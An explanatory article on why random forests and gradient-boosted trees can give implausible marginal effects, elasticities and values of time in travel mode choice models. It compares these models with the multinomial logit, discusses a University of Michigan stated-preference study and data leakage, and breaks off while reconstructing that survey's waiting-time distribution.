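# Marginal effects and elasticities from random forests and gradient-boosted trees: why they can be implausible and how to get reliable ones

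## What marginal effects and elasticities are, and how tree ensembles predict choices

Marginal effects and elasticities measure how strongly people's choices respond when an option's price, travel time or other feature changes. For example, if the elasticity of bus use with respect to fare is −0.5, a 10% fare rise reduces ridership by about 5%. When no past fare change resembles the one a planner is considering, the planner estimates the elasticity by fitting a choice model to a survey of trips. The model gives the probability that a person picks each alternative, such as car, bus or walking, and the planner uses it to calculate how those probabilities would change with the fare.

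The multinomial logit (MNL) has been the standard choice model since the 1970s, but many analysts now also fit random forests or gradient-boosted trees. These tree ensembles combine the predictions of many decision trees. Comparative studies have repeatedly found that such classifiers match or beat the MNL on accuracy, according to the review in *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026), though they are harder to interpret as accounts of behaviour. The behavioural indicators that analysts compute from them (marginal effects, elasticities and values of time) can be near zero, have the wrong sign, or be infinite.

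### Utility and the multinomial logit

The MNL starts from utility, a number for how attractive an alternative is to a person. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits utility into two parts, U = V + ε. The researcher knows V except for some parameters and treats ε as random. The person picks the alternative with the highest U. V is usually a weighted sum of attributes, such as a constant plus β₁ × travel time plus β₂ × fare, and fitting the model means finding the weights β that make the observed choices most likely. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) uses this form as its conventional benchmark, with travel time, cost and headway (the interval between services) as the attributes.

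If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is close in shape to the normal, the choice probabilities take a simple form:

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

This formula, the softmax, turns any set of utilities into positive numbers that sum to one. Utilities of −0.5 for driving alone, −1.5 for sharing a car and −3.0 for transit give probabilities of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. Adding the same amount to all three utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between utilities.

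### Marginal effects and elasticities

The marginal effect is the change in a predicted probability per unit change in one input, with the others fixed. For the MNL it follows from differentiating the softmax. Koppelman and Bhat (2006), in *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, written for the US Federal Transit Administration, cover the derivation, and the online edition of the chapter, tfresource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, gives the result for an alternative's own attribute x:

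∂P/∂x = βP(1 − P)

The effect is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals β/4, and shrinks towards zero as P nears 0 or 1. A minute's delay therefore has little effect on someone who almost never or almost always takes the bus.

For a 20-minute bus trip, a time coefficient β of −0.1 per minute and a traveller whose probability of taking the bus is 0.35, the marginal effect is −0.1 × 0.35 × 0.65 = −0.0228. One more minute therefore lowers the probability by about 2.3 percentage points.

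An elasticity expresses the same response in percentages. The point elasticity is the derivative multiplied by x/P, which for the MNL equals βx(1 − P). In the example this is −0.1 × 20 × 0.65 = −1.3, so a trip that takes 1% longer (12 seconds) lowers the probability by 1.3%, from 0.35 to about 0.345.

Some papers omit the factor x from the elasticity formula. *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods* (Martín-Baos and colleagues, 2023) does this in its table of definitions and also labels the result an arc elasticity. Its version gives −0.065 in the example instead of −1.3. This is a 6.5% fall in the probability per extra minute, and it would be sixty times larger if the analyst measured time in hours. The standard elasticity has no units, so planners can compare it across studies.

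A 10% fare rise is too large to treat as infinitesimal, so analysts use an arc elasticity, which is the percentage change in the probability between two points divided by the percentage change in the input. If the bus trip lengthens from 20 to 22 minutes, the MNL probability falls from 0.35 to 0.306. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit*, take the starting values as the base, which gives a 12.6% fall for a 10% rise in time, or an arc elasticity of −1.26. The tfresource chapter uses the midpoint of each pair of values as the base, which gives −1.41, while the point elasticity is −1.3. Differences of this size between two papers may therefore come only from the choice of formula.

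Travellers who leave the bus switch to other alternatives, so the probabilities of those alternatives must rise by the same total. In the MNL, the cross-elasticity, which is the percentage change in another alternative's probability per 1% change in x, is −βxP. Here it is +0.7 for both the car and walking. The two are equal because the MNL has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of any two alternatives does not depend on a third. Tree ensembles do not have this restriction, which is part of their appeal.

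### Averages over people

Since the effect depends on P, it differs from person to person. Glasgow (2022), in *Interpreting Discrete Choice Models*, stresses that it varies with the value of the input being changed and with the values of all the others. An analyst who wants a single figure for a population therefore has to choose how to average. The marginal effect at the mean is the effect for a hypothetical person who has the average value of every input. The average marginal effect is the mean of the effects calculated for each person.

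These two measures can differ a good deal. Suppose two travellers choosing between bus and car face the same 20-minute bus trip and have the same β of −0.1, but other differences give one a 0.1 probability of taking the bus and the other 0.9. Each has a marginal effect of −0.1 × 0.09 = −0.009, so the average marginal effect is also −0.009. A hypothetical person with average utilities has a probability of 0.5 and a marginal effect of −0.025, almost three times as large, though nobody in the sample responds that strongly. In Glasgow's worked example, on how mosquito net use falls with altitude, the two measures agree at −0.063 per thousand metres. Most researchers prefer the average marginal effect because a person with average inputs may be impossible, for instance someone who is 56% female.

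To find how total ridership responds, the planner has to weight each traveller's elasticity by their probability of taking the bus. The first traveller's elasticity is −1.8 and the second's is −0.2, so the plain mean is −1.0. But the second traveller accounts for nine-tenths of expected bus trips, so the weighted mean is −0.36.

### Willingness to pay and the value of time

Willingness to pay is the amount of money a person would give up for one more unit of an attribute. In a model with linear utility, it is the attribute's coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, with the sign reversed because cost lowers utility. The value of time is willingness to pay to save travel time. It is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient, which is already positive because both coefficients are negative. For commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area, tfresource's *Data Assembly and Estimation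 of Simple Multinomial Logit Models* reports coefficients of −0.0513 for each minute of travel time and −0.0049 for each cent of cost, which give a value of time of 10.5 cents a minute, or roughly $6.30 an hour.

In general, the value of time is the ratio of two derivatives of utility, and it can vary. When the same chapter replaces travel time with its logarithm, the model fits the data better, and the value of time becomes about $84 an hour on a five-minute trip, $14 on a half-hour trip and $7 on an hour-long one. So even a logit with two or three coefficients can give very different values of time depending on the curve the analyst assumes.

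In the MNL, the marginal effects of time and cost on the probability both contain the factor P(1 − P). This factor cancels when one effect is divided by the other, so the ratio of marginal effects equals the ratio of coefficients. This suggests that a value of time can also be calculated from a model without utilities, by dividing the marginal effect of time by that of cost. Zhao and colleagues caution that such measures rest on utility theory, in which money can compensate for time and leave a person equally well off, and that machine-learning models lack this foundation.

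### How a tree, a forest and a boosted ensemble predict

The data for a tree ensemble usually has one row per choice, with separate columns for the time and cost of every alternative and for the person's age, income and other characteristics. Some earlier studies gave the model only the attributes of the chosen mode. Zhao and colleagues argue against this because people choose by comparing alternatives. Planners also need data on the modes people didn't choose, because a model trained without the bus fares available to car drivers cannot predict how many of them a lower fare would attract.

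A decision tree sorts the rows of data into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests. To choose each test, the fitting algorithm tries cut points on every input and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose 35 of 100 surveyed travellers took the bus. With bus against everything else, the index for the whole group is 1 − 0.35² − 0.65² = 0.455. Suppose also that 30 of the 60 travellers with bus times below 22 minutes took the bus, against 5 of the 40 with longer times. Splitting at 22 minutes gives an index of 0.5 in the first group and 0.219 in the second, an average of 0.388 when weighted by group size. If no other cut gives a lower average, the algorithm uses this one and repeats the search inside each group.

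The final groups are called leaves. To predict for a new traveller, the tree applies its tests from the top until the traveller reaches a leaf, then returns the share of training travellers in that leaf who took the bus. If the tree above stopped after one split, it would give a probability of 0.5 for any bus time up to 22 minutes and 0.125 for any longer one. A function like this, which is constant between jumps, is called a step function. Averaging or summing trees produces more and smaller steps, but the result is still a step function.

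A random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages them. Each tree is fitted to its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the data and equal to it in size, and each split considers only a random subset of the inputs (*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, 2025). This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel. Zhao and colleagues grew 500 trees and let each split choose among 12 inputs. Depending on the software, the predicted probability of the bus is either the average of the leaf shares or the fraction of trees that vote for the bus.

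Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the ensemble so far. The usual formula, here in the notation of *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026), a study of cement, is a starting value plus a sum of M shrunken trees:

ŷ(x) = ŷ₀ + Σₘ η Tₘ(x)

The learning rate η is a number below one that limits how much each tree changes the prediction. For a choice among several alternatives, the ensemble builds one such sum, a score, for each alternative, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In each round the algorithm adds one tree per alternative, fitted to the difference between the observed choice (1 if the alternative was chosen, 0 if not) and the current predicted probability. If a traveller took the bus and the model gave it a probability of 0.35, the bus tree's target for that traveller is 1 − 0.35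 = 0.65. If the model gave the car 0.45, the car tree's target is 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. Suppose the new bus tree puts the traveller in a leaf with value 1.0. With η = 0.14, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, the bus score rises by 0.14. If the other scores stay the same, the bus probability rises from 0.35 to 0.38.

The score plays the same role as V in the MNL, but it comes from trees instead of coefficients, and the score for the bus may depend on any column, including the driving time. Martín-Baos and colleagues describe XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, as counting votes as a forest does, but it sums scores. Their conclusion that the probabilities take only finitely many values holds either way.

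Nobody can tell how a tree ensemble's predictions respond to a variable just by reading its rules. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six splits deep, takes 32,000 rules to write out (*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, 2025), whereas the MNL has a single coefficient for travel time.

### Measuring the response of any fitted model

We can solve this by changing the input and predicting again. Let Q be the predicted market share of the bus, which is the average predicted probability of taking the bus across everyone in the sample. Averaging probabilities is better than counting each person's most likely choice. If a hundred people each have a probability of 0.45 for the car, 0.35 for the bus and 0.20 for walking, averaging gives the bus a 35% share, but counting gives it none.

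Shift the input x by Δ for everyone, leave all other columns alone, and compute the share again. The marginal effect is

[Q(x + Δ) − Q(x)] / Δ

and the arc elasticity, with Δ now a proportion such as 0.1, is

{[Q(x(1 + Δ)) − Q(x)] / Q(x)} / Δ

For the fare question, the planner multiplies every fare by 1.1 and runs the whole survey through the model again. If the bus share falls from 20% to 19%, the elasticity is (−0.01/0.20)/0.1 = −0.5. These formulas come from Zhao and colleagues, who divide by the absolute value of Δ, which reverses the sign of the elasticity only for a fare cut.

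The procedure also works with other models. Glasgow uses it on a logit model of mosquito-net use and finds that if every woman surveyed had received a malaria education message, predicted use would rise from 76.4% to 77.5%. The procedure differs from partial dependence because it starts from each person's own fare, while partial dependence sets the input to the same value for everybody. Analysts can restrict the average to one market segment, such as car owners, as *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System* (2019) does. That paper's calculations leave out people whose changed input would fall outside the range of the data.

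Martín-Baos and colleagues approximate a derivative for one person by moving the input a small amount h in both directions and computing [P(x + h) − P(x − h)]/(2h). They apply this to every model they compare, assuming that the fitted function approximates a smooth one. A tree ensemble's function is flat between jumps, so the result depends on h.

### When a result is implausible

A behavioural indicator is implausible if it has the wrong sign, if its size is far from established estimates, or if it is zero, infinite or undefined where people evidently respond.

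The sign of an elasticity is the easiest property to judge. A longer wait or a higher fare makes an alternative less attractive, so its own elasticity with respect to either should be negative. Zhao and colleagues note that logit modellers may choose a worse-fitting model over one with a positive coefficient on waiting time. Flexible models, however, sometimes imply that slower or more expensive journeys attract passengers. *DeepLogit* (2025), a study of route choice with neural networks, reports two networks with positive elasticities for in-vehicle time on trips under 40 minutes, and another with positive fare elasticities just above the minimum fare of S$0.92.

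The size of an effect is a looser criterion, because true responses vary with the place, the trip and the traveller. The studies that Zhao and colleagues cite generally find that a transfer deters passengers more than five extra minutes of travel would, and that a minute of waiting deters them slightly more than a minute in the vehicle. A model that treats a transfer as equivalent to three minutes of travel is therefore suspect, but it may be right if the transfer is unusually convenient.

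Zero marginal effects cause the most trouble in ratios. If a model's predictions do not change with cost, the denominator of the value of time is zero and the ratio is infinite. If they do not change with time either, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. A zero effect can be plausible for one person, since someone whose probability of taking the bus is close to 0 or 1 should barely react to one more minute. An average effect of zero over a whole market is much harder to believe.

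## A random forest that predicted well and gave unreasonable elasticities

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction and behavioral analysis of travel mode choice*, compared a random forest with logit models on a survey about a proposed transit service. The forest predicted people's choices much more accurately, but it implied far less sensitivity to waiting and transfers than the logit models did. Zhao and colleagues judged the forest's elasticities more favourably in their 2018 preprint than in the journal article.

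### The survey and the models

The respondents were faculty, staff and students at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Each of them first estimated the time, cost and wait of the journey to work by car, by bus, on foot and by bicycle. The survey then described RITMO Transit, a new system that would replace the existing buses with four frequent routes and on-demand shuttles. Each person chose between driving, walking, cycling and the new service in seven hypothetical situations. This is a stated-preference survey, which records what people think they would do.

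The transit trip varied between situations, taking 6.2 to 34 minutes with up to two transfers and up to two additional pickups, which are stops where the shuttle collects other passengers. The wait was 3, 5 or 8 minutes, according to *Modeling Heterogeneity in Mode-Switching Behavior Under a Mobility-on-Demand Transit System*, a companion paper on the same data. After cleaning, 8,141 choices remained, seven from each of 1,163 people. Respondents picked transit in 35.3% of these choices, walking in 29.0%, cycling in 20.9% and driving in 14.9%.

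The preprint compares nine models, including two logits, the MNL and a mixed logit. A mixed logit lets some coefficients vary from person to person, here those on transit time and parking cost and the constant for transit. It is the usual choice when each person answers several times, because it accounts for the similarity between one person's answers. In both logits, the utility of a mode depends only on that mode's own attributes and the traveller's traits.

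The other seven are machine-learning classifiers, all given the same 16 columns. The tree-based ones are the random forest, gradient-boosted trees, bagged trees (a forest in which every split may use any input), and a single tree cut back to six leaves. The other three are a neural network with one small hidden layer, a support vector machine, which draws curved boundaries between the classes, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another.

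### Predictive accuracy

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the choices at random into ten parts and predicted each part with models fitted to the other nine. In the preprint, the random forest predicted 85.6% of the held-out choices correctly, against 64.7% for the MNL and 63.1% for the mixed logit. Bagged trees (85.4%) and boosted trees (85.0%) did almost as well, and the support vector machine reached 77.2%. The neural network (64.6%) did about as well as the MNL, and the single tree and naive Bayes were both below 60%.

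The forest also predicted market shares most accurately, which is what logit modellers care most about. Its errors in the predicted shares, summed over the four modes, averaged 0.025, compared with 0.040 for the MNL and 0.059 for the mixed logit. The mixed logit fitted the full data much better than the MNL but predicted worse, which the preprint attributes to overfitting.

### Marginal effects and elasticities

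They measured responses by worsening one feature of the transit trip for everyone and recalculating transit's predicted share. The preprint gives these marginal effects, in percentage points per extra minute, transfer or pickup. The last row is the arc elasticity for a 10% longer trip.

| Change in the transit trip | MNL | Mixed logit | Neural network | Forest, all choices | Forest, in-range choices |
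|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait time | −2.93 | −2.96 | −0.58 | −0.83 | −1.16 |
| One more transfer | −10.69 | −11.66 | −6.27 | −4.60 | −5.10 |
| One more pickup | −8.13 | −7.74 | −2.54 | −2.08 | −3.41 |
| Travel time | −1.94 | −0.87 | −2.45 | −1.63 | −1.63 |
| Arc elasticity, travel time | −0.89 | −0.49 | −1.28 | −1.07 | −1.08 |

The forest's estimates all have the right sign. Its travel time elasticity is close to the MNL's and lies between those of the MNL and the neural network. For the other three features, even the forest's larger estimates are only 40 to 48% of the MNL's. A planner using the MNL would expect adding a transfer to everyone's trip to reduce transit's share from about 35% to 25%, while one using the forest would expect it to fall to about 30%.

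The two forest columns differ because the last one excludes out-of-range observations. Nobody in the survey faced a wait longer than 8 minutes, so the trees have no cut points above 8, and adding two minutes to an 8-minute wait cannot change the prediction. Each of these cases contributes a zero to the average in the other column.

The means and standard deviations in the preprint imply that about 29% of the choices had the longest wait, 39% had two pickups and 10% had two transfers. If the forest's response is exactly zero for the 39% with two pickups, dividing −2.08 by the remaining 61% should give the in-range figure. The result is −3.4, which matches. The same calculation reproduces the corrected figures for waiting and transfers. The correction therefore removes the forced zeros but doesn't change the forest's response inside the observed range, which is still well below the logits'.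 The corrected pickup figure also leaves out the 39% of choices with two pickups, so it describes a different group.

Dividing each marginal effect by the effect of one minute of travel time gives a penalty in minutes. For the forest, Zhao and colleagues used the in-range figures.

| Equivalent minutes of transit travel time | MNL | Mixed logit | Neural network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 5.5 | 13.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
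| One extra pickup | 4.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| One minute of waiting | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Without the correction, the forest's penalties would be 2.8, 1.3 and 0.5 minutes. Even with the correction, the forest implies that people prefer a minute of waiting to a minute of travel.

### How the verdict changed

The MNL's penalties for transfers and waiting agree with earlier research, while the forest's are smaller. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless argued that the forest's results "may still be sound", for two reasons. Their transit travel time already includes some time outside the vehicle, which people dislike more than time inside it, so dividing by its effect makes every penalty smaller. Also, passengers who book a shuttle through an app can wait at home, which makes waits and transfers less unpleasant.

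Both reasons could explain why this survey might give smaller penalties than earlier research. But the forest's penalties are smaller than the logits', and that difference has to come from the models, because they used the same travel time variable and the same answers about the same service.

In the article's abstract, Zhao and colleagues call the forest's marginal effects and elasticities "behaviorally unreasonable" when computed by the standard approach. They report that modifications to overcome the limitations of tree-based models improved the results "to some extent", and conclude that there appears to be a trade-off between predictive accuracy and behavioural soundness. The abstract gives no numbers. The modifications are probably of the kind already in the preprint, which drops out-of-range observations and uses a two-minute step for waiting time. If so, "unreasonable" refers to the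 size of the effects, since their signs are all correct in the preprint.

Later papers have cited the study for both conclusions. Three of its four authors wrote the 2019 companion paper, which summarises the study as showing that machine learning can produce marginal effects and elasticities comparable to those of logit models. Martín-Baos and colleagues cite the published article as a warning that a standard random forest may give unreasonable marginal effects and elasticities.

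### Is the logit the right yardstick?

A small effect is a mistake only if the true effect is larger. The true effect is unknown here because the service was hypothetical, so there is no observed ridership to compare with. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in the preprint.

The two logits also differ from each other. A transfer is equivalent to 5.5 minutes in the MNL and 13.4 in the mixed logit, and the travel time elasticity is −0.89 in the MNL and −0.49 in the mixed logit. Compared with earlier research, the mixed logit's value for waiting, 3.4 minutes per minute, looks at least as odd as the forest's 0.7. The MNL looks best, but it assumes that every extra minute lowers utility by the same amount, whether the trip takes 8 minutes or 30.

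Real travellers may not behave like that. In the forest's partial dependence curves, the probability of choosing transit hardly changes for trips under 10 minutes or over 25. Travellers also seem more sensitive to waits below 5 minutes, and the first pickup puts off more people than the second. The preprint builds these bends into logit models by giving a variable different coefficients over different intervals, and reports that the fit improved. This is some support for the forest, but the intervals were chosen using the forest's curves from the same data, so the fit was likely to improve anyway.

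The flat stretches at the ends are weak evidence of thresholds. Transit times averaged 18.7 minutes with a standard deviation of 4.8, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, only about 3% of the choices involved a trip under 10 minutes and 9% one over 25. Trees make few useful cuts where data are sparse, so their curves go flat there whatever people do. The boosted model in the companion paper also shows a flat stretch below 10 minutes, but above that the probability of switching to transit falls almost in a straight line for current drivers and bus users, with no sign of levelling off at 25.

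Other irregularities in tree models are harder to explain as real preferences. In *Modeling Heterogeneity*, the predictions for individual respondents show some walkers and bus users becoming more likely to switch to the new service when it requires one transfer instead of none. The paper suggests that some students misreported their preferences, since these cases are more common among students than among faculty. The pattern could equally be noise in the fitted trees. *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar case from a survey on Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train in Switzerland. The choice probabilities from a random forest do not move steadily in one direction as the train's cost rises.

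The companion paper also shows that the estimated effect can depend on the direction of the change. In the boosted model, adding a transfer lowers transit's share by 5.3 points, while removing one raises it by 8.7. These effects make a transfer equivalent to 2.0 minutes of travel time when it is added and 3.5 when it is removed. Part of the difference arises because the two averages cover different choices. About 90% of the choices had room for another transfer, but only about 23% had one to remove.

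Thresholds would not explain the whole gap in any case. They change where along the range people respond, but the forest's average response across the steps it can register is less than half the MNL's. The forest's curve for travel time has the clearest flat stretches, yet the two models agree best on that variable.

### The same people in the training and test data

The accuracy figures have a weakness too, because the models were almost always tested on people whose other choices they had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues mention in the preprint that data with several choices per person can be split by assigning each choice to a part at random or by keeping all of a person's choices together. They assigned choices at random, as earlier studies had done. With seven choices per person and ten parts, the chance that none of a person's other six choices is in the training data is 0.1⁶, or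 one in a million. The companion paper also drew its test set choice by choice, so its accuracy of 89.3% has the same weakness.

This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data. It favours flexible models, because a person's age, income, home location and usual mode are the same on all of that person's rows, and a model with enough capacity can find the matching rows and copy the answer. The MNL cannot do this because it has one coefficient per variable.

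Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice*, measured the effect on travel diaries, in which people record all their trips over one or more days. On a Dutch survey, a random forest reached 91.4% accuracy when Hillel split the trips at random and 58.3% when each person's trips stayed together. A logistic regression, equivalent to a simple MNL, scored about 58% both ways. Keeping each person's trips together also lowered accuracy by 20 to 35 points for bagged trees, boosted trees and the support vector machine, but by less than one point for a neural network with one hidden layer.

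The Michigan results have the same pattern. The four models that scored 77% or more are the four types whose accuracy fell sharply in Hillel's test, and the neural network and the MNL both scored 65%. This suggests that much of the forest's 21-point lead comes from leakage, but Hillel did not analyse the Michigan survey, and leakage may inflate accuracy less there. A diary often contains the same trip several times, usually by the same mode, whereas the Michigan respondents saw a different transit trip in each task and could change their answer.

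Random splitting also affects which model the analyst selects. Hillel tuned boosted trees on a London travel diary using both random and grouped splits. Tuning with the random split led to trees up to 13 levels deep, compared with up to 6 for the grouped split. The deeper trees gave worse probabilities on a later year of data.

Leakage may also help explain the weak elasticities, though this is an inference that none of these papers tests. How the analyst splits the data does not change what a forest learns from a given set of rows, but a random split gives a higher test score to a forest that uses a respondent's repeated rows to predict. The driving, walking and cycling times are the respondent's own estimates, and together with income and stated preferences they nearly identify a person. A deep tree can use them to put most of one respondent's rows in a single leaf, which then returns that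 person's usual mode. Adding three minutes to the wait doesn't move the respondent out of the leaf, so the predicted choice stays the same.

The preprint ranks the inputs by how much their splits reduce the Gini index, and the ranking fits this account. The times for walking, driving and cycling come first, and personal traits such as income and current mode rank 5th to 10th. Pickups, transfers and waiting time, which varied between the tasks, rank only 11th, 12th and 13th out of 16. But this score tends to favour inputs with many possible cut points, so a variable with three values would probably rank low anyway.

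The travel time result counts against the inference. Transit time also varied between tasks, and the forest's marginal effect for it is 84% of the MNL's. If the forest mainly identified people, its response to transit time should have been weak too, unless transit time itself helps to identify them. That is possible because the survey derived it from each person's own driving and bus times. An analyst could test this by tuning the forest again with each respondent's seven choices kept together and recalculating the marginal effects.

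## Why small changes in an input often change nothing

Leakage may be one reason the Michigan forest responded so weakly to waits and transfers. Another reason applies to every ordinary tree ensemble, however the analyst splits the data. The prediction does not change until the changed input crosses a cut point, so a small change in a fare or travel time often has no effect.

### Flat between the cuts

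The small tree described earlier gives a bus probability of 0.5 for trips up to 22 minutes and 0.125 for longer ones. Its derivative with respect to bus time is therefore zero everywhere except at 22 minutes, where the prediction jumps and no derivative exists.

Fonseca, Medeiros and colleagues (2018), in *BooST*, write a tree's prediction as a sum over its leaves. Each leaf's value is multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the traveller's data fall in that leaf and 0 if they do not. If an input changes without crossing a cut, no indicator changes, so the prediction stays the same.

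Averaging trees adds more steps, but the prediction is still flat between them. Suppose a second tree gives 0.45 for bus times up to 25 minutes and 0.15 above that. The average of the two trees is 0.475 up to 22 minutes, 0.2875 from 22 to 25, and 0.1375 above 25, so it has three levels instead of two. Boosted predictions are also flat between steps, because a fitted boosted ensemble differs from a forest only in summing its trees instead of averaging them, as *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) points out. Applying a softmax keeps them flat, because the softmax of constant scores is constant.

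Boosting libraries build trees and handle categories differently, but they all produce functions that take finitely many values, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). The only requirement is that each leaf returns a constant, as *StepDIRECT* (2022) explains, so trees that fit a regression line inside each leaf are an exception.

Most people in a sample are on a flat stretch of the prediction function rather than at a jump. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that derivatives are unsuitable for interpreting tree ensembles.

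### Why accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate derivatives

Martín-Baos and colleagues set out two conditions for reliable behavioural indicators. The model's probabilities must be close to the true ones, which is enough to estimate market shares accurately. The derivatives of those probabilities must also be close to the true derivatives, because elasticities and values of time depend on them.

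They then prove that, under mild technical conditions, the best model in a family predicts choices as well as someone who knew the true probabilities. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities vary continuously with the inputs, that exact ties between alternatives are negligibly rare, and that some model in the family can approximate the true probabilities as closely as desired. The proof only requires the approximation error to stay below half the gap between the alternatives' probabilities, because the model then ranks the alternatives in the right order.

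Step functions satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which do not involve derivatives. A forest can therefore in principle reach the lowest possible prediction error with a derivative of zero wherever one exists. This means that good predictions are not evidence of good derivatives. It does not mean that a model's derivatives will be wrong, because the theorem also applies to smooth models, some of which have accurate derivatives.

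Smooth models can fail in the same way. Fonseca and colleagues replace each hard cut with a soft one, using a logistic curve to move the prediction gradually from one leaf's value to the next. A parameter γ sets how abrupt the change is. With a soft cut at 22 minutes and the leaf values above, the derivative for a 20-minute trip is −0.039 per minute if γ = 1 and practically zero if γ = 5. In a simulation, they fitted one such tree to data generated by y = x³ plus noise. The fitted values were tolerable, but Fonseca and colleagues called the derivatives "completely unreliable". To fix this, they boost many soft trees.

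### A staircase with a hundred steps

Suppose the true probability of taking the bus is f(x) = x for x from 0 to 1, and a tree ensemble approximates it with 100 equal steps. It predicts 0 for x below 0.01, then 0.01 up to 0.02, and so on up to 0.99 on the last step. The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope within each step is 0, while the true slope is 1.

The difference would hardly affect standard measures of fit. Analysts often use the log-loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each person's actual choice. Where the true probability is 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the prediction raises the expected log-loss from 0.6931 to 0.6933.

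The analyst therefore has to measure the effect with a finite change. With an increase of 0.001, only people within 0.001 of the next jump cross it. They make up 10% of the sample if people are spread evenly. Their predictions rise by 0.01, which gives an effect of 0.01/0.001 = 10. The other 90% get 0. The average effect is 1, which is the true slope, although nobody in the sample has an effect anywhere near 1. (Strictly, the average is 0.99, because 100 steps have only 99 jumps and people on the top step have nothing left to cross.)

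A smaller increment makes the individual results worse here, although in calculus it gives a better approximation of the slope. With an increase of 0.0001, 1% of people get an effect of 100 and 99% get 0. With an increase of 0.01, everyone below the top step crosses exactly one jump and gets the correct effect, 1.

If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the effect calculated from an increase of Δ in the input is within 2ε/Δ of the true change per unit. For this staircase ε is 0.01, so the error could be as large as 20 when Δ is 0.001 but no more than 0.2 when Δ is 0.1. Accurate probabilities therefore guarantee accurate responses to changes that are large compared with the model's error.

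The average is right only because people are spread evenly over the steps. If everyone had x = 0.505, an increase of 0.001 would change no predictions and the average effect would be 0. If everyone had x = 0.5095, the same increase would take them all across a jump, and the average effect would be 10. Survey data are often spread unevenly because they bunch at round values, such as a fare of $2.50 or a trip of 15 minutes.

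### Dividing one staircase by another

A usable value of time for one person needs both marginal effects, of time and of cost, to differ from zero. Suppose a small increase in time changes the prediction for 10% of travellers, and a small increase in cost changes it for an independent 10%. The individual values of time are then:

| | Cost changes the prediction (10%) | Cost changes nothing (90%) |
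|---|---|---|
| Time changes the prediction (10%) | 1% usable | 9% infinite |
| Time changes nothing (90%) | 9% zero | 81% undefined (0/0) |

Even the usable 1% depends on the step sizes the analyst chooses. If one more minute and ten more cents each lower a traveller's probability by 0.01, the effects are −0.01 per minute and −0.001 per cent, so the value of time is 10 cents a minute. If adding only five cents had crossed the same jump, the cost effect would be −0.002 per cent and the value of time would be 5 cents a minute.

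Dropping the infinite and undefined values and taking the median doesn't help either. In this example, that leaves nine zeros for every nonzero value, so the median is zero. Martín-Baos and colleagues filtered out such values, and the forest's median value of time for public transport in London was 0.00. Many zero time effects would produce that result, though other flaws in the forest could have contributed.

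The 10% shares are worse than those in some applications. When the same paper changed each input by 5% of its range in simulated data, only about 1% of the forest's ratios were infinite or undefined, and fewer than 0.1% of XGBoost's were.

A safer calculation averages the time effects and the cost effects over the sample, then divides the average time effect by the average cost effect. When observations are spread evenly over the steps of the prediction function, both averages are close to correct, so the ratio is too. The ratio is a single value of time for the whole sample, so it doesn't show how that value varies between people. If the value varies, the ratio gives more weight to people whose predicted probability is near 0.5, because their predictions respond most.

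### Beyond the last cut

The zeros that out-of-range observations produced in the Michigan survey can arise with any input, because the model's prediction stops changing once that input is above its highest cut. If the highest fare in a survey is $3.00 and all fares are raised by 10%, the model predicts no response from passengers who already pay $3.00.

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forest trained on values of x between −5 and 5, where y equals x² plus noise. They raise x by 1 for each observation and record the change in the prediction. The true change is 2x + 1, which grows from 9 at x = 4 to 11 at x = 5. But raising x by 1 moves any observation above 4 beyond the training data, where the forest's prediction stays at about 25, its value near x = 5. The calculated change should therefore shrink from about 9 to nearly 0 over the same interval. The effects in their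 plot become irregular in this region, and Scholbeck and colleagues advise against interpreting them.

The prediction can go flat before the input reaches its highest value in the data. The highest cut must leave enough people above it to fill a leaf, and the leaf's prediction is an average over all of them. For any one person, the prediction can go flat even earlier, because only the cuts on that person's path through the tree affect it.

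An MNL's predictions keep changing outside the data because the model extends its fitted curve. The extension can be too steep or too shallow if the true utility bends where nobody has observed it, but it is at least recognizable as a forecast. An exact zero from a forest is easy to mistake for evidence that people don't care about the input.

### What happened to waiting time in the Michigan survey

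This explains some of the numbers Zhao and colleagues reported. The reconstruction below uses their published averages because the preprint does not include the individual predictions.

Waits in the survey were 3, 5 or 8 minutes, with a mean of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 2.07. Both figures are possible only if three-sevenths of the choices had a 3-minute wait, two-sevenths a 5-minute wait and two-sevenths an 8-minute wait. Each respondent answered seven questions, so the survey probably showed the 3-minute wait in three of them and the other two waits in two each. This gives a mean of (3×3 + 2×5 + 2×8)/7 = 5 and a standard deviation of √((3×4 + 2×0 + 2×9)/7) = 2.07.

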